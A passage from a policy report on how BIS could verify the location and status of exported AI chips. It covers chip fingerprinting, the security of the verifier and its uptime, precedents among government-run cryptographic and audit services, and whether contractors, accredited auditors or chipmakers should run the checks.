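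No agency is currently responsible for bringing this expertise together. Commerce could assign that job in the Chip Security Act's final rule by naming one official who may immediately block a key and requiring manufacturers to share production numbers when someone finds a serious flaw. This would cost almost nothing. If an agency waited until the first key was broken, it would have to negotiate both arrangements during the emergency.

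### Recognising the chip itself

Tee and Happel suggest identifying a chip by the tiny physical differences that manufacturing leaves between chips of the same model, instead of by a stored key. In their method, many of the chip's processing units try to add one to a shared counter at once. The order in which they reach it varies from chip to chip and serves as the fingerprint.

An attacker could easily record and replay a fixed fingerprint, so the server sends the chip a seed, an unpredictable number that changes which threads take part in the race and how long they wait. Before selling the chip, the manufacturer would record its fingerprints for a large set of seeds. A server could later send the chip an unused seed from that set, compare the answer with the record and time the reply.

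The researchers rented 24 NVIDIA H200 chips from a cloud provider and ran the test 10 times on each chip with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in all. They matched a single new fingerprint to the right chip 98.8% of the time. When they took two new fingerprints and used the better match, they identified the right chip every time.

This result is promising, but it comes from only 24 chips. With so small a sample, the perfect score is still consistent with an error rate of 1.5%, according to the researchers' confidence interval. At that rate, two million daily checks would produce 30,000 errors, compared with 2,000 innocent failures in the earlier example. Telling millions of chips apart would also be harder, and the researchers say it would probably take more fingerprints from each chip. They have not yet shown that fingerprints stay the same after shipping, a restart or a change in temperature.

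Timing is also a problem, because each run took about 2.9 seconds and location checks depend on milliseconds. If the run time varied by 1%, or 29 milliseconds, the verifier would have to add 2,900 km to the circle around the chip. An owner might also speed up the calculation, for example by overclocking the chip, and use the time saved to hide a longer journey for the signal. Anyone who could simulate the chip fast enough could do the same.

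Registration would also be a burden. A chip checked daily for five years would need 1,825 unused seeds. If the factory ran each seed eight times, as the researchers did for their reference set, that would take about 12 hours per chip. Chips already in the field have no such record, and inspectors would have to supervise its creation because owners could not be trusted to do it alone. Fingerprints are therefore unlikely to be a workable substitute in the week a fleet's keys fail. They could be useful as a second test for new chips if a laboratory first tried hard to defeat the fingerprints, ideally with NVIDIA's knowledge of the chips' internal design.

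### Defending the verifier

Even if every chip kept its key safe, attackers could target the service that checks the chips. A central verifier would hold a signing key and probably a list of where much of the world's AI hardware is, both of which foreign intelligence agencies would want.

R Street Institute argues that location checks would give attackers two new targets. One is the protected area inside the chip, which would gain a communication path it lacks today. R Street says this would defeat the area's purpose. The other is the network of landmark servers, which would have a route to every chip it tracks.

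The government's defences have also weakened. Bhakta (2026) reports in *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the lead civilian agency for protecting federal networks, has lost about a third of its workforce since early 2025. Those dismissed included members of its red teams, who attack systems to find their weaknesses. BIS would want such specialists to test a verifier before smugglers did. In August 2025, CISA and two other agencies warned that hackers linked to the Chinese state had got into American telecommunications networks. That access could let them disrupt timed replies.

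The best reply to R Street is that the damage from a breach depends on what the service can do. Intruders who took over a service that only received signed reports could steal its records, pass smuggled chips or fail legitimate ones. Staff would have to find the intruders, replace the signing key and repeat the checks, but the chips would keep running in the meantime.

A service that can disable chips, such as the one Representative Foster's licensing proposal would need, is much more dangerous, because intruders could block license renewals on purpose. Baker and colleagues urge caution with any verification system that also enforces the rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve each enforcement action. That would protect against a single corrupt official or stolen password, but it would not keep chips running if all the approvers were offline.

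R Street's first objection is too broad. NVIDIA's chips already sign reports in answer to a nonce, and the host computer can carry the messages, so the protected area does not need an open connection to the internet. But landmark servers must send something to the chip, and firmware that handles it badly could let an attacker in. The safest design would accept a nonce of fixed length, return a signature and ignore everything else. An evaluator could examine firmware that simple far more thoroughly than a general remote-control system.

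Stolen records are a harder problem, because a reporting service needs records of where chips should be. BIS could limit the harm by keeping buyers' names in a separate system and giving the verifier only keys and permitted locations. A thief would then learn where the chips were but not who owned them, although a site with 50,000 chips would still be easy to identify. Military and intelligence sites should probably stay out of the system and rely on inspections by people with security clearances.

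With these limits, a reporting service looks defensible for a government that can hire a small, capable operations team, but a licensing service would need a much better team.

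## Uptime and the record of government-run verification systems

The operations team has to be better if an outage can stop data centres, as under Representative Foster's licensing proposal, than if it only leaves a gap in BIS's records.

A short gap in the records does little harm. A chip that a smuggler moves to China during a three-day outage is still in China on the fourth day, so the verifier notices three days late that it has stopped responding. The verifier would miss the move only if someone took the chip, used it and brought it back before the service recovered, and three days of computing would hardly justify that effort. A gap of several months would be more serious, because investigators would be asking about shipments that people had forgotten.

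### Hours lost and grace periods

Engineers usually express uptime as a percentage of the year, which has 8,760 hours:

hours lost per year = 8,760 × (1 − availability)

A service with 99.9% availability is down for 8.8 hours a year, and one with 99.99% is down for 53 minutes. Reaching the higher level usually takes spare servers in a second location and someone on duty at all hours to deal with faults.

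The difference matters a great deal if chips stop working as soon as the service goes down. With the two million chips in the earlier example, 8.8 hours of downtime a year would lose owners about 17.5 million chip-hours. If a chip rents for $2 an hour (again an illustrative figure), they would lose $35 million a year, compared with $3.5 million at 99.99% uptime.

With a grace period, the length of the longest single outage matters more than total downtime, so the yearly availability percentage is much less important. If a service went down for 15 minutes every night, its availability would be just under 99%, but no chip with a two-day licence would stop. One outage of 43 days, the length of the US government shutdown of October and November 2025, would lower availability to 88% in an otherwise perfect year and could stop every chip in the fleet.

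The chips also have to renew early. If a chip asks for a new licence only when the old one is about to run out, even an hour's outage can stop it. The rule is:

longest outage that every chip survives = licence length − time between renewals

| Licence length | Chip renews | Longest outage that every chip survives | Effect of a 43-day outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | On the last day | None | Chips stop for 13 to 43 days |
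| 30 days | Every week | 23 days | Chips stop for 13 to 20 days |
| 30 days | Every day | 29 days | Chips stop for 13 to 14 days |
| 60 days | Every 20 days | 40 days | About 15% of chips stop, for up to 3 days |
| 60 days | Every day | 59 days | No chip stops |

Chips with 30-day licences would therefore easily keep running through a week's outage if they renew at least weekly, but not through a shutdown as long as the one in 2025. Leaving two million chips idle for thirteen days would cost about $1.2 billion at $2 per chip-hour, far more than any estimate of the cost of the verification service itself.

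Longer licences would help chips keep running through interruptions, and they would give ordinary smugglers little extra benefit. A smuggled chip would run for up to 60 days instead of 30, and the extra month is under 2% of a five-year working life. Longer licences are a worse choice if someone extracts chips' keys, because the issuer can refuse to renew a licence but cannot easily recall one that a chip already holds. The issuer could use short licences in normal times and longer ones before a planned interruption. This would suit government shutdowns well, because everyone knows in advance when funding will run out.

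### BIS during the 2025 shutdown

BIS kept most of its staff at work during the shutdown but stopped most of its licensing. According to a summary by AAEI (2025), an association of exporters and importers, the Commerce Department's guidance exempted almost 70% of BIS employees from furlough because the department considered them essential or paid them from other funds. International Trade Insights (2025) said BIS would generally stop processing licence applications and accepting new ones, except in emergencies. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) expected investigations and enforcement related to national security to continue.

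At least one of BIS's computer systems also stayed up. *BIS Provides Priority Processing for SNAP-R During Shutdown* (Miller, 2025) reported on 31 October that BIS had posted a notice on SNAP-R, the website through which exporters apply for licences. Exporters could request faster review of anything urgently needed for US national security or the safety of life and property. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, this applied to both new and pending applications. The notice suggests that absent staff were a bigger problem than the computers, though it doesn't prove that every system ran without interruption. By 31 October, a 30-day licence issued on the last day before the shutdown would already have expired.

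An automatic service might have kept renewing chip licences throughout if its servers had been paid for in advance. But if a data centre's chips had wrongly failed a check, a person would have had to correct the record, and Commerce would have had to decide whether that person's work was exempt. US law lets agencies without an appropriation continue mainly with work that protects life or property, or that has other funding. Enforcement is easier to justify as protecting life or property than routine licence renewal is.

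Money that does not expire at the end of the fiscal year would help, such as the $94 million that the Senate's draft would let BIS keep until spent. Without such money, BIS would also face extra work when it reopened after a shutdown. The trade agencies returned to "massive backlogs" after the 35-day shutdown of 2018–19, according to the law firm Thompson Hine's *Federal Government Shutdown* (2025).

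### Certificates with nobody to renew them

That earlier shutdown also disabled machines that had been working. Websites use certificates to prove their identity to a browser, and each certificate has an expiry date. By mid-January 2019, more than 80 certificates on US government websites had expired, according to a count by the internet services company Netcraft reported in *U.S. Government Website Certificates Are Not Being Renewed Due to the Shutdown* (Neto, 2019). The count later passed 130.

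On many sites, the browser displayed a warning that visitors could click past. Other sites, such as manufacturing.gov, had instructed browsers never to connect without a valid certificate, and iTnews' *US .gov sites dropping like flies as certs expire* describes that site as completely inaccessible. The stricter setting protects better against impostors, but it also turned a missed renewal into a full outage, as a chip licence would.

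Preventing certificates from expiring during a funding lapse costs little. In its guide *How to Prevent Security Certificates From Expiring During a Lapse in Operations*, the General Services Administration (GSA), which provides shared services to other agencies, tells staff to list their domains before funding lapses and renew every certificate due to expire within three months. GSA also notes that the person who buys certificates is usually not the one who installs them, which may explain how renewals get missed. GSA uses a free service that renews its certificates automatically every three months.

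The companies that make browsers and issue certificates have since agreed to shorten certificate lifetimes in steps, to 47 days by 2029, so agencies will practically have to automate renewal. An attestation service would have several certificates of its own. It could automatically renew those on its web servers, but renewals that use the keys at the top of the chain normally require several people to be in the same room, so an agency would have to schedule them well away from any funding deadline.

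### The passports that officers could not fully check

A longer failure involved a task very similar to attestation. In 2005 the State Department began issuing electronic passports. Each contains a chip with the holder's details and photograph, signed with the department's secret key. GAO's *Border Security* (2010) found that the department controlled its signing keys well. The failure was at the border, where the Department of Homeland Security had to check the signatures.

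In lanes with a suitable reader, the officer's workstation compared the data on the passport's chip with the printed page. It could also check the data's signature using a certificate stored in the passport, but it did not check who had issued that certificate. A forger could have generated a new key pair, signed a false identity with the private key and put a certificate for the public key in the same passport. For an AI chip, the equivalent mistake would be to accept a correctly signed report without checking that its certificate chain leads to NVIDIA's root.

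Homeland Security had tested the missing step and knew how to do it. Officials said it never went into service partly because the department had not identified a unit to run the database of public keys. The department had also bought 500 chip readers but in 2006 deployed only 237 of them, at 33 airports. Responsibility for the readers then moved from the programme that had bought them to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which set aside no money to install the rest. Officials added that the chips were slow to read, which made the whole function seem less important.

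The department agreed with GAO's recommendations in 2010. Eight years later, CBP still had no software to verify the signatures, according to *Wyden, McCaskill Urge Customs and Border Protection to Turn On Anti-Forgery Features* (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2018). Senators Ron Wyden and Claire McCaskill wrote to CBP about this and asked for a working system by January 2019. CBP deployed one in June 2022.

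*Wyden Applauds CBP for Upgrading Borders Security*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, reports that CBP has since used the system to validate more than 3 million passports from countries whose citizens can visit without a visa, and that the system contributed to 12 arrests. CBP could by then verify passports from all of those countries except Andorra. That is about one arrest for every 250,000 passports, so an officer could work for years without seeing a forgery that the signature check caught, which may help explain why nobody hurried. The arrest count also excludes forgers whom the check deterred.

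This case resembles the Chip Security Act more closely than any other in this section. Congress required a security feature, manufacturers supplied it, one organisation signed the data and another had to check it. Checking came last because nobody was responsible for it and it had no budget. Under the Act, NVIDIA could likewise ship chips that sign valid reports for years before BIS could use them.

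### Contracts that run out

NIST's National Vulnerability Database, which lists known flaws in software and hardware, failed in a different way. It ran well for years and then lost its staff. Records arrive automatically, usually within about an hour of publication, and contract analysts then add details such as how serious each flaw is and which products it affects.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) explains how the work stopped. The contract was open only to small businesses, and in January 2021 a larger company bought the contractor. NIST's managers knew by July 2022 that they would need a replacement. But the contract lapsed in February 2024, the new one began in May, and the new team was not fully trained until November. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, had also withdrawn its contribution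 of nearly $3.8 million a year, about half of the database's funding. The official in charge was unwilling to ask for more money because the laboratory had other priorities.

NIST promised to clear the backlog by September 2024. That would have required processing about 6,200 flaws a month, and NIST has never processed more than 5,000. The backlog grew from about 13,000 at the start of June 2024 to over 27,000 by the end of 2025. In April 2026, NIST conceded that it could not clear the backlog and announced that it would move the older entries to "Not Scheduled" (NIST 2026). It now adds details only to the flaws it considers most important.

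NIST attributes the failure to a 263% rise in reported flaws between 2020 and 2025. It says it processed nearly 42,000 in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. The Record's *NIST to limit work on CVE entries as submissions surge* (2026) reports that, according to a senior official, staff numbers stayed at 21 while the work grew. NIST's auditors blame a lack of planning. NIST had no strategic plan for the database, gave analysts other tasks, and for months would not use similar data from CISA, which was paying the same contractor to do some of the same work.

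Each explanation seems right for a different period. Poor planning caused the stoppage in 2024. But the auditors themselves estimated that fully trained analysts doing nothing else could have processed about 5,300 flaws a month, so NIST would have missed its target anyway.

The servers stayed up throughout. In the month before 7 April 2026, about 300,000 users downloaded an average of 22 terabytes a day. The service would have looked healthy if judged by uptime, even though much of what users downloaded lacked the analysis they came for.

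An attestation service could fail in the same way. Suppose the investigators in the earlier example, who receive 20 cases a day, lost three months to a lapsed contract. They would return to 1,800 open cases. Clearing that backlog would take 900 days, or about two and a half years, if they could handle 22 cases a day, and they would never clear it at 18 a day. A verifier therefore needs to measure uptime by both how often its servers respond and how long a failed check waits for someone to look at it.

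The database's main source, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program, nearly lost its funding in April 2025. The program gives every publicly known flaw a unique identifier, so that security teams around the world can be sure they are discussing the same problem. MITRE, a non-profit organisation, runs it for CISA. On 15 April MITRE warned that the funding would end the next day, and CISA extended the contract that night (Nextgov, *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse*, 2025). According to The Record, federal records showed a $57.8 million contract with an option for another 11 months, to 16 March 2026.

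The service never went down. CPO Magazine reports that Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, later called the episode a "workflow issue" with contract paperwork and denied that CISA had intended to stop the funding. According to The Record, several members of the programme's board privately disputed CISA's account and asked to see the exact terms of the contract. Whatever CISA intended, users could not tell whether this was a paperwork delay or a decision to close the programme.

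CISA and MITRE have since renegotiated. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the CVE programme appears to have become a protected line in CISA's budget. If so, the scare made its funding more secure. Some board members had meanwhile set up a foundation so that no single government would control the programme.

Neither programme verifies anything cryptographically, so they are weaker technical precedents than the passports, but they are good precedents for how an agency funds a service that outsiders rely on every day.

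### Services that have kept running

Governments also run cryptographic systems that work, some of them larger than any likely fleet of enrolled chips.

| Service | Approximate scale | Who runs it | Who pays | If the central service fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US military and federal identity cards | Over three million military cards, plus those of civilian agencies | The Defense Department; civilian agencies, many through a shared GSA service | The agencies, which pay GSA fees if they use its service | Issued cards keep working while computers hold current revocation data |
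| Directory of passport keys | About 100 participants, mostly states | The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), through a contractor | Participating governments, through fees | Border agencies use the copies they have downloaded |
| EU digital tachograph keys | Millions of lorries and coaches | The European Commission for the root key; national authorities below it | Public budgets; hauliers and drivers buy the devices and cards | Existing devices and cards keep working |
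| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) remote monitoring | Over a thousand cameras, plus electronic seals | The IAEA | Member states, which pay around €150 million a year for all nuclear safeguards | Cameras store their recordings until the link returns |

The identity cards are the best evidence that the US government can manage keys in large numbers. When an employee logs in, the card signs a nonce, much as an AI chip does, and the computer checks the card's certificate. NIST's standard for the civilian cards gives issuers 18 hours to cancel a card they cannot get back, and that limit would be a reasonable starting point for blocking a stolen chip key.

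But most cardholders cooperate with the government. They want to log in, usually report a lost card, and come to an office every few years to collect a new one. The owner of a diverted chip would do none of this. The cards are therefore a close comparison for the registry, signing keys and revocation service, but a poor one for investigating failures.

ICAO's directory collects the certificates that countries use to sign passports and shares them with border agencies worldwide. It only checks that each upload is in order and publishes it, and has no part in deciding whether a traveller may enter. The directory opened in 2007, three years before GAO examined the American border. Few countries had joined by then, but the department responsible for the border had nobody to load the keys, so even a complete directory would not have helped.

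For chips, a similar directory could distribute certificates and reference values from several manufacturers to several governments, but it could not handle location checks, because a landmark server has to time each reply as it arrives.

A tachograph records how long a driver has been at the wheel, and new lorries and coaches in the EU have needed a digital one since 2006. The device signs its records, so police at the roadside can tell whether anyone has altered them. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre in Italy holds the root key and uses it only to certify national authorities, which then arrange keys for the devices and drivers' cards. Because the root key has this limited role, hardly any drivers would notice if it were unavailable for two weeks.

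In one respect, a tachograph is more like an AI chip than an identity card is, because the person who has it may want it to report something false. Some hauliers have put a magnet on the vehicle's motion sensor so that the tachograph records a rest while the driver is on the motorway, and the record still carries a valid signature. Stopping this takes workshops that inspect the device every two years and officers who know where to look. Similarly, someone would have to visit the data centre to find out whether a valid signature came from a decoy computer.

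The IAEA uses cameras and seals to monitor nuclear material in places that inspectors cannot visit every day, and many of these devices send protected data to the agency's headquarters in Vienna. The agency aims to detect a diversion within about the time that a state would need to turn the material into part of a weapon: roughly one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. BIS could use similar reasoning to set grace periods, with a shorter one for a cluster of 50,000 of the newest chips than for a university's few hundred old ones.

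A state can still switch the system off. Iran stopped giving the IAEA its camera recordings in February 2021 and removed 27 cameras in June 2022, after which the agency could not reconstruct how many centrifuges Iran had made. The agency had good enough equipment and staff, but it lacked the power to make Iran keep the cameras running. A verifier of AI chips abroad would depend on owners and host governments in much the same way.

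### Why some of them last

Eight cases are limited evidence, especially since auditors write long reports about failures and seldom write about a service that has run without trouble for 15 years. Still, the cases fit some explanations better than others.

The use of contractors explains very little about how reliable these systems have been. Contractors worked on NIST's vulnerability database and ran the CVE Program, but a contractor also runs ICAO's directory. The harm at NIST occurred because managers let the contract lapse despite 19 months' warning that they needed a new contractor.

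Stable funding fits the record much better. The vulnerability database depended on another agency for half its money, under an agreement renewed each year. CBP inherited the passport readers without a budget for them. ICAO's participants and the IAEA's members, by contrast, have a standing obligation to pay, though some governments pay late. An attestation service funded from whatever BIS had left over each year would be in the same position as the database and the passport readers, and no clause of the Chip Security Act would prevent that.

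A narrow task helps too, mainly because software can do more of it. Signing a few national certificates or publishing a list takes little judgement once the procedure exists. Much more judgement is needed to work out which products a software flaw affects, and the same would be true of working out why 200 chips in Johor had stopped responding. This suggests that BIS should expect more trouble from the investigations than from the verifier. It should also fund the two separately, so that a growing caseload does not reduce the money for keeping the keys safe.

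It also matters whether anyone notices a failure and can act on it. If the military's card system broke, officers who could not log in would report it within minutes. Users of the vulnerability database also noticed its problems quickly, and over 50 security professionals wrote to Congress and the Commerce Secretary in April 2024. But users paid nothing for the service and could not make NIST fix it. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General surveyed the signatories, and 75% of respondents said they now relied on the database less. At the border, unchecked signatures delayed no one, so only auditors and two senators complained.

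This makes a reporting service harder to keep working than one would expect from its modest uptime requirement. If it broke, honest owners would carry on working, smugglers would benefit, and BIS would see fewer alerts, which an overworked office might mistake for a drop in smuggling. With a licensing service, every data centre would notice an outage, and their complaints would probably keep the service well funded, but each serious failure would cost them a fortune. That would be a bad reason to choose licensing, because there are cheaper ways to make a failure visible.

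One way to test the system is to enrol some chips that ought to fail. BIS could keep a few in Virginia, register them as being in Singapore, and not tell the staff who handle alerts. If a test chip passed, the location check would be broken. If it failed and nobody opened a case within a week, the investigators would be overwhelmed or absent. Every quarter, BIS could send Congress the results, the number of open cases, and the age of the oldest. Twenty such chips would cost less than about $1 million to buy, and would have revealed a fault like the one at the passport desks within days.

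## Handing the work to contractors, auditors or the chipmaker

BIS could outsource most of the work of running a verifier and investigating its alerts. A contractor could run a service that the government owns. Private auditors approved by BIS could check chips for the companies that trade in them. Or the chipmaker could run the service and report to BIS. These options leave BIS with very different amounts of control.

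| | Contractor | Accredited auditors | Chipmaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The government | The chips' exporter or importer | The chipmaker, which can pass the cost on to buyers |
| Who owns the data | The government, if the contract is well written | The auditors and their clients, apart from what they must report | The chipmaker, apart from what it must report |
| Who can be dismissed | BIS can replace the contractor | The client can change auditor, and BIS can withdraw accreditation | BIS can reject the service but cannot replace the chipmaker |

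Suppose 200 chips in Johor stop responding and their owner gives a poor explanation. A contractor risks losing its contract with BIS if it accepts the explanation too easily, whereas an auditor is paid by the owner and risks losing that client if it objects. NVIDIA would have to report one of its own customers, and if it did so reluctantly, BIS could not replace NVIDIA by handing the chips' firmware to a rival.

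Using auditors also spreads the records across firms. If the owner used a different firm at each of three sites, nobody would automatically notice that the owner had given three different accounts of the same missing chips.

### The work a contractor may not do

US agencies may not hire contractors to perform "inherently governmental" functions. The Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 defines these as functions so closely tied to the public interest that federal employees must perform them. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy's *Policy Letter 11-01, Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* (2011) gives agencies two tests for classifying work that no list or statute already classifies.

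Under one test, work is governmental because of its nature, so arresting someone counts however little choice the officer has. Under the other, which concerns discretion, work is governmental if the person doing it can commit the government to one course of action over another, unless rules limit the choice and an official can overrule it. Contractors may still use judgement, for instance in choosing a technique or recommending an action.

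The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for government purchasing, contains the same ban. The government is rewriting the FAR, but this part has barely changed. An official must still certify in writing that a planned contract contains no inherently governmental work, according to Schwabe's *Part 7* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the old and new wording. The Commerce Department adopted the new wording effective 15 January 2026 and kept the policy letter in force, according to Bradley's *Procurement Memorandum 2026-06* (2025).

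The FAR Council (2026), which writes the regulation, has since proposed making the new text permanent. Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two* explains that the ban would move to another part of the rulebook without changing in substance. Under another proposed change, any section not required by statute would expire after four years unless the council renewed it. Agencies might therefore have to revisit some of the detail, though the statutory definition would remain.

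The rules divide attestation work roughly as follows. The policy letter does not discuss alerts, keys or civil investigations, so the entries for them are inferences from the two tests.

| Job | Could a contractor do it? | What BIS would have to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Running the verifier and landmark servers | Yes | The ability to supervise the work and replace the contractor |
| Reviewing an alert | Yes, under written rules | The power to overrule, and the decision in hard cases |
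| Visiting a data centre | Yes, with close supervision | Approval of the inspection |
| Blocking a stolen key | Yes, if a written rule fixes when | The power to reverse the block immediately |
| Opening an investigation | No for criminal cases, and probably not for civil ones | The whole decision |
| Imposing a penalty | No | The whole decision |

Running the servers is the easiest job to contract out, but the policy letter requires an agency to have enough of its own experts to manage any "critical" function, meaning one it needs to stay in control of its mission. If BIS came to rely on attestation to find smuggled chips, running the verifier would almost certainly count as critical.

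The Office of Federal Procurement Policy lists "provision of inspection services" as work that contractors may do if the agency supervises them closely, but it reserves the approval of inspections for federal employees. A contractor could therefore count the servers in Johor and test a sample, but a BIS official would decide whether the site had passed.

Alerts are the hardest work to hand over, because a contractor who closes one has in effect decided that the government will not pursue it. The policy letter warns against contractor work that is so close to the final product that it pre-empts the official's decision. If a contractor handled all 7,300 cases a year in the earlier example and one BIS official signed off each result, the official would have about 16 minutes per case, enough to read a summary but not to telephone the internet provider. BIS could keep real control by writing rules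 for routine cases, such as a power cut confirmed by the utility, and requiring the contractor to refer all other cases to BIS.

The reserved list also includes approving federal licences. Under Representative Foster's proposal for chips that need a licence to run, a contractor could operate the renewal servers, but BIS would have to decide who qualified for a licence.

These rules cover only companies working under a government contract, so they don't apply to an auditor hired by an importer or to NVIDIA when it checks its own chips. BIS still could not give either of them the power to punish. In FCC v. Consumers' Research (2025), the Supreme Court let a private company help run a telephone subsidy programme because the company was subordinate to the agency, which made the final decisions. An auditor that only collected evidence and reported it to BIS would probably be permissible under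 that ruling.

### An audit market for exports

Grunewald, in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, written with his IAPS colleague Onni Aarne, proposes a way to check exports without BIS hiring most of the inspectors. It would work as follows:

1. BIS requires an audit for certain exports, either as a condition in a licence or through a licence exception, which lets a company export without applying for a licence.
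2. Firms apply to BIS for accreditation and submit an audit plan for approval.
3. The importer chooses an accredited firm and pays it.
4. The auditor makes random visits, checks that the number of servers is right and examines a few closely. It may also develop cheaper methods.
5. The auditor reports any evidence of a violation to BIS, which investigates and decides on penalties.

Aarne and Grunewald think accountancy firms, inspection companies such as SGS and TÜV, manufacturers and start-ups could all compete for the work. The licence exception would give honest companies a reason to take part, since many would rather pay an auditor than wait a long time for a licence.

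One estimate is that about 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give auditors a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a random chip within six months, if they visited larger sites more often. The inspections would cost an estimated $2.5 million or so a year for that many chips, or 0.005% of the chips' purchase price.

That comes to 840 visits a year at about $3,000 each. The earlier example assumed that a visit took two people a week, which would cost nearly $9,000 at $200,000 per person per year. At that cost, the total would triple to about $7.5 million. This would still add only about 0.015% to the price of the chips, so cost is a weak objection to the scheme.

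The 95% estimate depends on most chips being in large data centres. Auditors would make 420 visits in six months, so even if they never visited the same site twice, they could cover 950,000 chips only if the sites they visited held an average of about 2,300 each. That may be true of chips in general, but smugglers choose where to operate, and a shell company with 64 chips in a rented room would be among the least likely to get a visit. BIS would have to require extra visits to small and newly formed buyers, which would raise the cost per chip.

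### Who the auditor is working for

An importer has little reason to hire the auditor most likely to find a problem. Aarne and Grunewald rely on BIS's standards to prevent a race to the bottom, since firms would compete on price only after BIS had approved their plans. But competition would tend to push quality down to the lowest level that BIS couldn't tell from good work, so the scheme still depends on BIS's ability to catch bad auditors.

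Evidence from the clothing industry supports the worry. Palmarozzo (2023), in *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution*, compared four ways a global clothing brand sourced auditors to check working conditions at its suppliers. The brand's in-house auditors did better audits and recorded more violations. The data cover one company's supplier factories, so they are weak evidence of how large the difference would be for chips.

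The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. For some plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other engineers repeat a sample of the readings. These auditors falsely reported plants as compliant much less often, and the plants cut their pollution.

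BIS could copy this by collecting a fee from importers and assigning the auditors itself. This would reduce the competition that Aarne and Grunewald want, because importers could no longer choose the cheapest firm. The tradeoff looks worthwhile because audits cost so little compared with the chips.

Liability would give auditors another reason to be careful. Under the proposal, BIS could penalise an auditor that failed to carry out its approved plan. But an auditor that followed a weak plan and mistook dummy servers for real ones would still have complied. BIS would share the blame for approving the plan, so it might be slow to admit that the plan was bad. A stricter rule could make auditors liable for missing signs of fraud that a competent inspector would have noticed, though auditors would charge more to cover the risk.

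An audit could also change the exporter's liability. NVIDIA and server makers are generally not responsible for what happens after a distributor resells their chips unless they knew someone meant to divert the chips, according to Avellar and Grunewald. If they see warning signs, they must ask questions, and they may not deliberately avoid finding out. A report of missing chips would be such a sign, so an exporter that received it could no longer safely sell to the same buyer. This would make audits more powerful, but it would also give exporters a reason to prefer vague reports. Auditors should therefore send their findings to BIS and the client at the same time.

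BIS would have less power over foreign firms such as SGS, which is Swiss, and the TÜV companies, which are German. BIS could remove them from its list, but it would be harder to collect a fine or obtain their working papers if a foreign court or government objected.

### What auditors could check

Avellar and Grunewald found no BIS accreditation system for auditors of this kind in 2026, so BIS would have to write the standards and recruit the first firms before any auditor could start. Auditors could help with nine of the ten checks that Avellar and Grunewald describe.

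| Check | Auditor's part | Rated effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Trace a sample of chips from manufacturer to final site | Low |
| On-site inspection | Count chips and examine a sample | High |
| Fixed video cameras | Watch live feeds and question staff | Medium |
| Directed video tour | Tell staff where to point the camera | Medium |
| Random return of chips | Choose the serial numbers | High |
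| Customer identity checks | Look for hidden owners and banned buyers | Medium |
| Audit of those identity checks | Confirm that the exporter did them properly | Medium |
| Comparison of declared use with line of business | Check company records | Low |
| Audit of rented computing power | Review a cloud company's allocation and billing records | Medium |

The ratings are Avellar and Grunewald's own judgement, not test results. The table omits one check, ping-based location verification, which they leave to chipmakers, exporters and chip owners. Auditors could therefore take over much of the follow-up to a failed check, but BIS would still need someone to run the verifier.

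Several of these checks depend on documents the client supplies. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024), an article on export compliance audits, points out that end-use certificates are a company's statements about itself, and that smugglers will not incriminate themselves in them. An auditor has to compare the certificates with evidence the client does not control, such as a carrier's shipping records or a signed report from the chip.

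Audits of rented computing power have become more useful since BIS's rule on remote computing took effect in November 2026. Avellar and Grunewald, writing before the rule, suggest multiplying each chip's peak speed by its rate of use, the running time and the number of chips. This measures how much work a customer did, but BIS limits how much capacity a customer can use. An auditor would therefore add up the ratings of the chips rented to Chinese-owned customers at the same time. The auditor would also have to trace each customer's ultimate parent, which accountancy firms already do for banks.

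### The assessors of cloud security

The closest existing American model for export auditors is FedRAMP, which has checked the security of cloud services for federal agencies since 2011. A cloud company that wants government customers hires one of about 40 accredited assessors. The assessor tests the service and writes a report, and a government agency decides whether the remaining risks are acceptable. Assessors may not judge a system they helped prepare.

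FedRAMP shows that such a market can exist and that companies will pay for it, often $1 million or more including their own preparation. But the programme has been slow. By the end of 2024, after 13 years, agencies had authorised only around 350 services. The wait for the programme's final review had grown to about a year, even though private firms had already done the testing. The General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, then simplified the review and reported more than 100 authorisations in fiscal 2025, over twice as many as the year before.

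The shortage of government reviewers had therefore held back the private assessors' work. NIST's validation of cryptographic modules has the same weakness. An export audit programme could avoid some of this if auditors reported routine passes in a standard machine-readable format. BIS staff could then examine all the failures but only a sample of the passes.

GAO also found in 2019 that 15 of the 24 agencies it surveyed did not always use FedRAMP to authorise cloud services, as the rules required. BIS would face a similar problem with importers that had never hired an auditor, and it would need the chip registry to find them.

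Export auditors would have to be more suspicious than FedRAMP's assessors, and BIS would have to check them more often, because the incentives differ. A cloud company generally wants a secure service, since a breach would drive away customers, and the agency that accepts the assessor's report has its own data at stake. A smuggler wants the audit to miss the smuggling, and the importer suffers no harm if its chips end up in Shenzhen.

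### Firms that sell location checks

BIS or an exporter could also buy location checks from a specialist. GeoComply, best known for checking that online gamblers are where they can legally bet, reports that its technology runs on more than 200 million devices. *The Chip Security Act* (2026), a paper GeoComply issued with the advocacy group American Security Fund, describes how the company would locate AI chips. Several landmark servers, which GeoComply calls "Ground Truth" servers, would time a chip's signed replies. Each time would set a maximum distance between the chip and that server, and the chip would have to be in the area within all of those distances. The servers would also time one another to reveal any that had moved or reported false timings.

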